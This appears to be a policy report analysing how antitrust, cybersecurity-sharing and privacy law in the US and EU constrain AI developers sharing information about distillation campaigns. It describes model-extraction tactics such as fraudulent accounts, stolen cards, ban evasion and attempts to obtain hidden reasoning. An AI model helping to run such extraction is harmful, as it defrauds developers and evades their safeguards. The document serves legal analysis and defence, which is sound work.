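In April 2026 the White House promised to help AI developers coordinate against distillation, but it cannot exempt them from antitrust law. The developers say they are unsure what they can legally tell one another about extraction campaigns. Most technical indicators seem safe to share. Details of a customer's purchases are riskier, and an agreement among developers to refuse a customer could be illegal even if the customer is a distiller.

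### Why exchanges between competitors raise antitrust questions

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of justification. They judge most others, including most exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", by weighing the agreement's overall effect on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement probably raises prices or reduces output, quality or innovation. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefits.

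Exchanging information can harm competition even if nobody agrees on a price. If OpenAI knows that Anthropic is charging a bank $9 per million tokens, it has little reason to offer the bank $7. Three cases show how courts have treated such exchanges:

- In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge the same prices. The Supreme Court still found a violation, because the companies supplied about 90 per cent of the boxes made in the south-eastern United States and the exchanges kept prices from falling as they otherwise would have.
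- In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), makers of plasterboard phoned one another to check the prices they were offering. The Supreme Court held that such exchanges are not illegal per se and that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. It also rejected the companies' excuse that they needed to check prices to comply with a law on price discrimination.
- In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil companies of exchanging detailed data on what they paid managers and specialists. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead without any claim that they had agreed on salaries. It was concerned that the data were recent, specific and secret, and that the companies met to discuss them.

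An older case is more encouraging for AI developers. In the early 1920s, cement makers promised builders a fixed price for the cement needed on a particular job. When market prices rose, some builders used the same job to claim cement from several makers and took far more than they needed. The makers shared information about these contracts so that each could refuse to deliver the excess. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed this as a way to prevent fraud. A distiller that opens hundreds of accounts under false names with several AI developers is also deceiving multiple sellers.

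However, a good purpose is not always a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because, under the rule of reason, courts judge how a restraint affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that safety benefits should not be weighed against lost competition. Developers would therefore be wise to argue that sharing lowers the cost of protecting their products, and not to rely only on national security.

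The Justice Department can prosecute violations of Section 1 but normally reserves criminal charges for price fixing and similar offences. Private suits are a more realistic danger. A company that loses one pays three times the damage it caused, plus the plaintiff's legal fees.

### The 2014 statement and the review letters

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* in April 2014 to reassure companies. They wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that companies almost always share such information to protect their networks. They also said the information is usually very technical, like the unique string of data that identifies a virus, and does not reveal current or future prices,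 output or business plans. Because it covers a narrow subject, they thought sharing it was unlikely to help anyone raise prices or offer less.

Bill Baer, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, told reporters that this was "an antitrust no-brainer" (*Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*). He said companies would be fine as long as they didn't discuss matters such as prices and output.

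In the statement, the agencies called their analysis "intensely fact-driven" and warned that companies could still break the law if they used sharing as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets. In a 1998 letter about repairing computers for the year 2000, cited in a footnote to the statement, the Justice Department said it would be concerned if companies used the project to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. Braverman noted in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement also does not reduce liability under privacy laws.

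It is unclear how much of an extraction campaign the statement covers. The agencies quoted a definition of a cybersecurity threat that includes unauthorised access to an information system and manipulation of it. That definition, like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, fits extraction through fraudulent accounts much better than extraction by a customer that uses its real name.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would currently challenge the plan. Two of these letters concern cybersecurity.

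The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, wanted energy companies to exchange security practices, flaws in particular products and possibly live information about attacks. The Department of Justice (2000) had no objection. It relied on several promises from the institute:

- any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms;
- participants would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans;
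- nobody would recommend for or against a manufacturer's products;
- each participant would decide for itself what to buy.

The department added that the exchange might even help competition if it lowered security costs and consumers benefited from the savings.

In October 2014 the department sent a similar letter to CyberPoint, whose TruSTAR platform let members exchange data on attacks and work out solutions, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* (2014). CyberPoint's safeguards included anonymous reports and a promise by members not to exchange competitively sensitive information, according to a second National Law Review article.

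AI developers could adopt most of these conditions. Equal access would be harder because of the Forum's membership requirements. The ban on discussing future products could also be a problem, since the best defence against a distiller's method is often a change to the next model.

A review letter gives only limited protection. The department reserves the right to sue if the plan turns out to harm competition, and the letter does not bind the FTC, state governments or private plaintiffs. The department also publishes the request and its reply. Developers could ask it to withhold some supporting material, but distillers could still read the rest.

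### The withdrawn guidelines

The 2014 statement applied the framework in the two agencies' 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. In 2023, they had withdrawn their 1996 guidance on health care, which the statement also cited. Companies in many industries had used that guidance's conditions for safely exchanging price and cost data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers.

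The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, and court decisions such as *Gypsum* still apply. When the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, developers mainly lost an official explanation of how the agencies would judge them. In those guidelines, the agencies had also promised that they would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, but the leading AI developers would have far exceeded that share.

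In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* lists possible topics, including "information and data sharing" and conditional dealing with competitors. In the same announcement, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the previous administration had withdrawn the old guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and there was no public sign of new guidelines by early December.

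### What the developers asked and what they heard

According to the Hindustan Times, the unnamed people who said in April that antitrust uncertainty was limiting sharing also said the companies would benefit from "greater clarity". Meserole asked Congress for that clarity in June. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the think tank FDD had already urged the antitrust agencies to issue a new opinion on distillation. It argued that the 2014 statement left companies exposed to antitrust risk if they shared large amounts of user data or information used to set prices.

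The agencies have not publicly answered this question. Their most direct comments came in September, in response to a much bigger request. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could jointly slow AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson replied that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects this and other reactions. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety. He alluded to the 2014 statement and offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. The department was reportedly also considering new guidance. A senior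 US official said enforcers needed to hear more about planned collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The developers would probably get a clearer answer if they asked about distillation separately from a joint slowdown. Approving a slowdown would require the department to accept an agreement that delays new products, which is normally a serious restraint on competition. Sharing a distiller's network addresses does not raise that problem. The Forum could describe its planned exchange in a request for a business review letter, but there is no public sign that it or any developer has done so.

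Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a new exemption but thought guidance could help. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for review letters. The agencies have committed to fast replies before. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer questions about public health projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

### Five cases in rising order of risk

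Suppose Anthropic suspects a customer of running an extraction campaign and contacts OpenAI and Google. The table roughly ranks the actions Anthropic might take next. No court has ruled on any of these actions in the context of distillation.

| What the developers do | What competitors learn about the business | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a network address | Almost nothing | Very low |
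| Describe the extraction method | A weakness in the model | Low |
| Name the customer | Who buys from Anthropic | Moderate |
| Share the customer's spending and query volume | Possibly the price it pays | High |
| Agree that all of them will refuse the customer | What the others will do | Very high |

A network address is the easiest case because the 2014 statement uses one as an example. The agencies wrote that a company that knows where an attack is coming from can block it. The main exception is the address of a model router such as OpenRouter. Routers let application builders easily switch to a cheaper model, so if several developers blocked a router, they might also reduce competition among themselves.

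Describing a method is nearly as safe. Anthropic could explain that a distiller asks Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, and OpenAI could test whether that works on its own models. They would get into trouble if they also discussed how they planned to respond. Many customers like to see a model's reasoning, so developers compete partly on how much of it they show. If they all agreed to hide it, they would be agreeing to offer a worse product. Each should decide alone whether to hide it, without telling the others in advance.

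Naming the customer tells competitors who buys from Anthropic. Their salespeople could then try to win the account, which would be good for competition. The antitrust danger is that companies that know one another's customers can more easily avoid competing for them. A false name on a fraudulent account reveals little about who a company's customers are, and the cement case supports sharing information to prevent fraud. Naming a real company that may be innocent is more sensitive.

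Anthropic can reduce the antitrust risk by naming only customers it has specific evidence against, and by sending the names to security staff who do not set prices or sell to customers. A neutral analyst who reveals only matches would reduce it further. The Forum's rules on permitted uses also help, if someone enforces them.

The customer's spending and query volume are riskier because together they can reveal a price. Suppose the customer paid Anthropic $90,000 last month for 10 billion output tokens, or $9 per million. If the list price is $15 per million, OpenAI now knows that Anthropic gave a 40 per cent discount, and it needs to offer only a slightly larger discount to win the account. The box makers in *Container* exchanged the same kind of information.

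Many distillers buy ordinary subscriptions at published prices, so disclosing their spending reveals little about pricing that isn't already public. The risk is greater with large customers that negotiate their own rates. Anthropic could leave out spending and give the volume as a range, such as "over a million requests a week". That may be enough for another developer to recognise the pattern.

In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI encouraged companies to compare query volumes. This advice would help developers show that they had a legitimate reason to share this information, but it does not protect them from an antitrust suit.

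### Where sharing becomes a group boycott

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular customer or firm. American dress designers organized one in the 1930s because other manufacturers were copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply, a problem much like distillation. Through the Fashion Originators' Guild, the designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the Guild sent people to check the shops.

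In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild. The Court wrote that even if copying had been illegal in every state, the designers could not join together to restrain trade in order to stop it. A court could rule the same way against AI developers that agreed to refuse service to a distiller, even one that had clearly broken their terms of service.

Later decisions narrowed the rule, and courts now mostly reserve automatic illegality for boycotts in which powerful companies cut a competitor off from something it needs. They usually judge other boycotts under the rule of reason, where the customer's fraud might count in the developers' favour. But a Chinese laboratory that distills Claude is a competitor as well as a customer, and the leading developers supply most of the best models. If the developers also insist that Chinese companies depend on distillation, a joint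 refusal to serve them could look more like cutting a competitor off from something it needs.

A developer acting alone is free to refuse to serve a distiller. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company may generally choose its own customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and several companies can ban the same customer without agreeing to, since they may have seen the same evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a plaintiff must allege more than parallel behaviour.

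But plaintiffs can use the companies' messages to show an agreement. In the 1930s, a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose conditions on its competitors. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it, and they complied with most of the chain's requests. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer that the distributors had agreed with one another. An email to all six Forum members that said "we have banned this customer and suggest you do the same" would carry a similar risk.

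Suppose instead that Anthropic sends only its evidence. OpenAI searches its records, finds 300 matching accounts and bans them on Tuesday. Google finds six and watches them for another week. The different responses suggest that each company decided for itself. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), about finance companies that had exchanged information on a failing retailer's credit. The companies had made different decisions about the retailer at different times, which weakened the claim that they had conspired.

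Automation makes it harder for developers to act independently. If six developers promise to block every account on a shared list, they have jointly decided to block those accounts before any of them sees the evidence. It would be safer for each developer to decide for itself, as platforms do with the shared database of terrorist material. The group should not punish a member that keeps a customer the others have banned. Each company should also record why it acted, because it may have to explain the decision to a court years later.

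Competitors may lawfully petition the government together, even if they hope to harm a rival, as the Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case of 1961. Developers could therefore jointly ask for sanctions on a Chinese laboratory that distills their models. If officials imposed them, the law would require every American company to stop serving the laboratory, so the developers would not need a private agreement to refuse it.

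### Overstated fear or a club of large developers

Some argue that the developers overestimate the antitrust risk. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, told The Verge that antitrust law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety and security, so no exemption is needed. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that the companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. The security vendors in the Cyber Threat Alliance have shared indicators for over a decade despite competing directly. Congress also included an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information in the 2015 Act, though it is less certain how much of an extraction campaign the exemption covers.

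Developers may also hold back information because they don't want to reveal how much data they lost to a distiller, and they could cite antitrust law as a more responsible-sounding reason. The claim that legal uncertainty limits sharing comes mostly from unnamed people and from the Forum, which has an interest in more favourable rules.

A company lawyer could still reasonably worry, because official reassurance does not stop private suits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new private suit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow AI progress. The suit concerns a different kind of cooperation, but its plaintiffs could demand records of meetings where the same companies also discussed distillation.

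Critics worry that the largest developers will use security concerns to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The newsletter post *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that developers cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete, so a company that helps write a safety standard can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. It adds that the companies own parts of one another. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

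These critics mostly write about joint safety standards and a joint slowdown, but their argument also applies to distillation. When one developer enforces its ban on using outputs to build competing models, a start-up can switch to another developer. If the developers enforced their bans together, they could seriously hurt a small American company that used their outputs to build a cheaper model. They could call this a security measure even if the start-up had used its real name and paid its bills.

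A group that only exchanges evidence has much less power to do this, because any supplier that finds the evidence unconvincing can keep serving the start-up. The members could still harm outsiders by keeping useful warnings to themselves. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose rules helped members keep competing newspapers out. Sending descriptions of extraction methods to non-members would reduce this concern. The Forum could also let an outside auditor check how members use customer details, and let banned customers appeal to someone other than the company that reported them.

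The cartel objection is therefore weak against sharing addresses and methods, but strong against a common blocklist that members must obey. It is also a good reason to avoid a broad antitrust exemption. A review letter could approve sharing addresses and methods without protecting a boycott.

### How European competition law differs

All six Forum members sell in the European Union, so an exchange that complies with American law may still violate EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. The EU's courts presume that a company that receives a competitor's sensitive information and stays in the market will take that information into account, and a single meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply.

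Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official confirmed this approach for pricing software in March. The Commission does not need to prove a formal agreement if it can show concerted practices or an exchange of information. For AI developers, sharing the customer's spending would again be much riskier than sharing a network address. A developer that received spending information without asking for it should object at once and keep a record of the objection.

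European law lets companies defend a restrictive agreement if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages organisations to exchange information on threats and attackers' techniques but doesn't exempt them from competition law.

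The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but private plaintiffs in Europe can recover only their actual losses, not the triple damages available in the United States. A developer may therefore worry more about private suits in the United States and about the regulator in Europe.

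## The 2015 sharing law and customers' private data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts some exchanges between competitors from antitrust law and lets companies tell one another about attacks on their computer systems with little fear of a lawsuit. It is unclear whether AI developers can rely on the Act to discuss distillers, because Congress wrote it with hackers in mind and excluded some breaches of terms of service. The Act also does not release companies from their promises to customers. It was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

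### What the Act protects

The Act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators". In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify something on a list. Four of the entries could apply to an extraction campaign:

- a method of defeating a security control, meaning a safeguard against unauthorised interference with a system or its information;
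- a security vulnerability;
- the harm an incident caused, including a description of the information taken;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

The trick with encrypted reasoning that OpenAI found in July is a method of defeating a safeguard, so OpenAI could probably share it under the Act. A reseller's payment card details don't describe a method, so they would probably have to count as "any other attribute", a category that doesn't apply if a privacy law forbids the disclosure.

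Under the U.S. Code, a company may share an indicator with other companies or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law" if it does so to protect a system or its information. Recipients must obey any lawful restrictions the sender attaches. This requirement gives some legal force to a Traffic Light Protocol label or to the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to a threat. It can use software to do this. Suppose Anthropic shares a sample of a proxy network's traffic. It must delete a patient's name from a translation request if it knows the name is there, but it can leave in the card number used to pay for 350 fraudulent accounts.

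The Act protects private companies from liability for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with its terms, and courts must promptly dismiss suits over such sharing or receipt. The Act's liability section does not require the shared information to be accurate, so a customer wrongly named as a distiller might have no claim over the sharing. The Act does not require companies to share anything or to act on a warning they receive.

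The antitrust exemption is a little narrower than the liability shield. Private companies may exchange indicators without violating antitrust law, but only to help prevent, investigate or mitigate a "cybersecurity threat". The general permission to share also covers protection against a vulnerability, whether or not anyone is threatening to exploit it. Whether the antitrust exemption protects developers therefore depends on how the law defines a threat.

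The exemption can also cover foreign companies. The U.S. Code's definition of a private entity excludes foreign powers but not foreign businesses in general, so a European developer could take part in an exchange.

### Reports to the government

A company that reports an indicator to the government electronically normally gets the liability shield only if it uses a channel at the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Code exempts follow-up messages about an indicator already shared and reports to the company's own regulator. A developer that emails the FBI first may therefore lack the shield, though it can still report a crime. The president can let another agency run a second channel, but not the Defense Department, including the NSA.

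A developer cannot keep information from the NSA by using the Homeland Security channel. The department must pass on what it receives to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, as well as the Commerce, Energy, Justice and Treasury departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This may worry a developer's European customers more than a report to CISA alone.

Congress limited what officials may do with an indicator. They can use it to protect computer systems, identify the source of a threat, or respond to a specific danger of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. They can also use it to investigate certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. A prosecutor could use a reported card number against a reseller. Sanctions and export controls are not on the list of permitted uses, though officials could argue that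 penalising a laboratory is a response to serious economic harm.

Agencies may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, which should reassure developers worried by the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But shared indicators may still inform new cybersecurity regulations, and the restriction does not apply to facts officials learn in other ways. The Act also exempts shared indicators from public-records requests, so a distiller could not use such a request to learn what a developer had reported.

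### Whether an extraction campaign is a cybersecurity threat

The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action involving a computer system that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. Congress excluded any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of "a consumer licensing agreement", probably to stop companies from treating minor infractions, such as a teenager lying about his age, as cyberattacks.

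An extraction campaign therefore has to do more than break consumer terms and must also threaten one of the four kinds of harm. A campaign that involves fraud falls outside the exclusion, but the fraud does not by itself show that the campaign threatens the system.

Developers can argue that most known campaigns meet both requirements. The operators use false names, hide their locations and open new accounts after a ban. Many also try to obtain a model's hidden reasoning, which the developer keeps confidential. The definition covers an action that "may result" in a harmful effort, so the developer does not have to prove that the operators succeeded.

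A sceptical judge could reply that a model is there to answer questions. The distiller sent a paid query, and the system returned the same answer it would have given anyone else. The system kept running, no other customer lost any data, and the model's file stayed on the server. The harm to the developer's business came later, when the distiller trained a competing model. If that counted as harm to an information system, then copying prices from a competing shop's website might count too.

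In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered what counts as unauthorised access under a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make this a crime under the Act. By analogy, a customer with a valid account does not gain unauthorised access by training a competing model on the answers.

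*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is more helpful to developers. Power Ventures ran a website that collected Facebook users' data with their permission. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its network address, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses. A federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough to make the company liable, but that it was liable for continuing after Facebook withdrew permission. Distillers who open new accounts after a ban are in much the same position.

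The developers' reading seems stronger for campaigns that extract hidden reasoning, because these plausibly harm confidentiality. Evading a ban or a block on users in China is good evidence of unauthorised access, but whether it harms the system is still debatable if the distiller collects only ordinary answers. No court appears to have decided whether distillation is a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 Act.

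### Stolen cards and an honest business account

Suppose a reseller in Hong Kong opens 400 accounts with stolen payment cards and collects two million answers to coding questions for a Chinese laboratory. Using stolen cards is a crime, so the campaign is not solely a violation of terms of service. The access is also unauthorised, because Anthropic accepts the accounts only on the false assumption that the users own the cards.

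Anthropic would still have to show a threat to its system. It could argue that the reseller defeated the controls that limit who may use Claude, and that this harms the system's security. If a court agreed, the Act would protect Anthropic when it told OpenAI about the method, and probably when it shared the card numbers. The real cardholders are victims, so Anthropic should leave out their names, which OpenAI doesn't need to match the card numbers.

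Suppose a software company in Texas opens a business account under its own name, pays its bills, asks two million coding questions and trains a competing model on the answers. This breaks Anthropic's terms. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, because a contract with a business is not a "consumer" term of service. Even so, the company's conduct is probably not a cybersecurity threat, because it had permission to use the system and received only answers meant for it.

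If the Texas company also used the trick with encrypted reasoning, Anthropic could share a description of the trick under the Act. It would have a weaker case for sharing the company's name, because other developers don't need the name to fix the flaw.

Most of the known campaigns fall between these two cases. A distiller may buy ordinary subscriptions in bulk, with valid cards but false locations. The table compares the three cases, assuming the distiller collects only visible answers.

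| | Stolen cards | Subscriptions with false locations | Honest business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a breach of consumer terms? | No | Arguable, but less so after a ban | No, because the terms are commercial |
| Unauthorised access? | Yes | Probably, if the distiller evaded a block | No |
| Threat to the system or its information? | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not |
| Does the Act protect sharing? | Probably | Uncertain | Very unlikely |

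A developer that wants the Act's protection should therefore record the bans and blocks a distiller evaded, and any attempt to obtain hidden reasoning. The number of queries matters much less, because permitted queries do not become unauthorised when there are many of them.

### Boycotts and customer lists

Even if a campaign qualifies, the Act does not excuse every kind of cooperation against it. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act permits "boycotting" or exchanging "price or cost information, customer lists" or plans for future competition. The clause doesn't outlaw these activities, but it leaves them subject to ordinary antitrust law. The Act would therefore not protect developers that agreed with each other to refuse service to a distiller.

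The reference to customer lists is a bigger problem, since every suspected distiller is also a customer. Congress presumably meant lists a salesperson would want, not lists of criminals. If so, Anthropic could safely share the names of 400 accounts registered with stolen cards. A list of every account that used Claude heavily last month would be much closer to what Congress left outside the exemption, even if Anthropic labelled it a list of suspects.

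The accuracy of a developer's detector could therefore affect the developer's legal position. In the earlier worked example, 84 per cent of the accounts one developer flagged belonged to legitimate customers, so the developer should investigate the accounts before naming any of them. Comparing developers' lists by private set intersection would also help.

### Content and account records under US privacy law

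The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what some online services may disclose voluntarily. It has separate rules for the content of communications and for records about the customer, such as names, payment details and network addresses.

| | To another company | To a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and answers | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception or legal process applies |
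| Account and payment records | Allowed | Forbidden unless an exception or legal process applies |

If this law covers Claude, Anthropic can give a customer's card number to OpenAI more easily than to the FBI, because Congress was worried about the government getting people's records without legal process. The FBI can demand basic account details, including a card number, with a subpoena. It needs a court order for most other records and usually gets a warrant for content.

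A service can disclose content or records with the customer's consent, or when disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. The second exception seems to fit a developer reporting the theft of its model's abilities. But it covers only the provider's own interests, so it might not apply if Anthropic sent a distiller's prompts to OpenAI just so OpenAI could protect GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic would have a better case if it sent them because it needed OpenAI's records to identify the accounts attacking Claude.

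Whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI services is unsettled. The Act applies to services that let people message one another and to those that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A model API fits the second description fairly well because it processes customers' data for a fee. But the Act's rule on content protects data held by a processing service only if the provider may not use it for anything beyond storage or processing. Developers usually promise not to train on business customers' prompts but may train on consumer chats, so the business prompts may have more protection.

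In 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that JetBlue had broken this law by giving passengers' records to a defence contractor. It held that an airline with a website provides neither kind of service. An AI developer would be unwise to count on the same result, because it sells computer processing rather than flights.

The 2015 Act overrides these privacy rules for a description of an extraction method that qualifies as an indicator. It may not override them for a card number that counts only as "any other attribute", because that category excludes information that another law forbids disclosing. If it doesn't, a developer reporting a card number to Homeland Security would need an exception in the Stored Communications Act, such as the one for protecting its own property.

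### Promises to business customers

Many developers and cloud platforms, including Amazon, promise business customers to keep their data confidential. The 2015 Act does not override these promises, because the U.S. Code states that the Act does not "amend, repeal, or supersede" any contract or terms of service.

This is hard to reconcile with the liability shield, which bars lawsuits over sharing that complies with the Act. If Amazon gave Anthropic the prompts of a customer suspected of distillation, and the customer sued for breach of contract, citing the contract clause, Amazon would invoke the shield. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and Amazon has little reason to become the test case.

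Companies could avoid the dispute by changing their contracts. A cloud platform could reserve the right to share the account details and prompt patterns of customers it reasonably suspects of using false identities or evading a ban. Accepting these terms would also count as consent to the disclosure under US privacy law. Banks and hospitals would probably negotiate to exclude their prompts, but these exclusions would do little harm because distillers rarely sign large negotiated contracts.

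### EU data protection law

The 2015 Act overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorises, but it cannot override European law. All the large American developers sell to people in the EU, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much of the customer data they might share. The regulation protects people rather than companies, so a laboratory's name or a prompt template is not normally personal data, but an engineer's email address is, and a network address may be.

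The GDPR lets a developer use personal data without the person's consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The law's preamble lists preventing fraud and protecting network security as examples. Sharing a distiller's card number could qualify. Sharing whole conversations would be harder to justify, because the GDPR allows a developer to use only the data it needs.

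A company that receives someone's personal data from a third party normally has to tell that person within a month. It can delay if telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data, such as when a distiller would respond by opening new accounts. That reason no longer applies once the company clears the person. So an innocent customer whose details had passed between three developers could have a right to be told, though the US agencies advise against telling suspected distillers.

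When a business customer's prompts contain personal data, the developer usually handles that data on the customer's instructions, much as a payroll company handles staff records for an employer. If the developer gave these prompts to a competitor for its own purposes, the developer would exceed that role and become fully legally responsible for the disclosure.

Hashing reduces the risk but doesn't always take data outside the law. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. But OpenAI could identify a person by matching a hashed email address it receives to one of its own customers. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so developers have good reason to settle these questions before an urgent case arises.

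### The banks' rule on named customers

American banks are allowed to share much more about their customers than the 2015 Act clearly allows AI developers to share about distillers. Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets banks exchange information about named people and companies they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank that sees a customer receive odd payments can ask the sender's bank who the sender is and what other transactions went through the account.

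To get the legal protection, both banks must register each year with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They must keep the information secure and use it only for certain purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to open or keep an account. Sharing is voluntary, and the banks don't need to prove a crime first. They don't have to send the government a copy of what they share, though other rules may require them to report the suspicious activity.

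| | The 2015 Act | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Almost any company | Registered financial institutions and their associations |
| Subject | Cyber threats and vulnerabilities | Suspected money laundering and terrorist financing |
| Named customers | Possible if directly related to a threat, but customer lists stay outside the antitrust exemption | Expressly allowed |
| Using information to close an account | Not specifically mentioned | Expressly allowed |
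| Customers' contracts | Preserved | Cannot create liability for the sharing |

The last three rows address most of what developers are unsure about. A similar law for AI could let registered developers, cloud platforms and routers share the names and payment details of customers they suspect of fraudulent access. Congress could limit this sharing to customers who use false identities or stolen cards, or who open new accounts after a ban. That would exclude an honest company that merely broke its contract.

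Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and federal supervisors check how they do it. No comparable supervisor checks how AI developers treat customers they suspect of distillation. Money laundering is a crime, whereas adversarial distillation may be only a breach of contract. Even with supervision, people who lose their bank accounts often complain that nobody will tell them why. A law for AI developers would therefore need to give banned customers an independent appeal.

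Antitrust law would also need separate attention, because a list of heavy users reveals more about a competitor's business than a list of suspected money launderers does. Congress could let developers share a customer's name only when they have specific evidence against that customer.

### The Act's expiry and proposed renewal

Congress originally passed the 2015 Act for ten years, and it has since kept it alive through temporary funding laws.

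| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restores it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a lapse of a few days, a new law extends it to 30 September |
| 2 September 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to 11 December |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that the February law changed only the Act's expiry date. The law-firm article *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* says the renewal was retroactive to September 2025. Companies that shared information during the lapses therefore ended up protected, but they could not have known at the time that they would be.

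If the Act lapsed again, information shared before the lapse would stay protected, because the U.S. Code preserves the Act's rules for earlier actions. New exchanges would lose all the protections at once. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists these as the liability shield, the antitrust exemption, the exemption from public-records requests and the limits on regulatory use. Sharing would often still be lawful without them, and developers would lose less than banks would, since the Act may not cover much of what developers know about distillers.

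The House passed its annual defense bill by 216 votes to 212, according to The Record, and Section 1706 of the bill would extend the Act through 2035. Thirty-five business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep that section, MeriTalk reports. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a July vote to begin debate fell short, 50 to 46. House support does not guarantee renewal, since the previous year's compromise defense bill left it out, according to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*.

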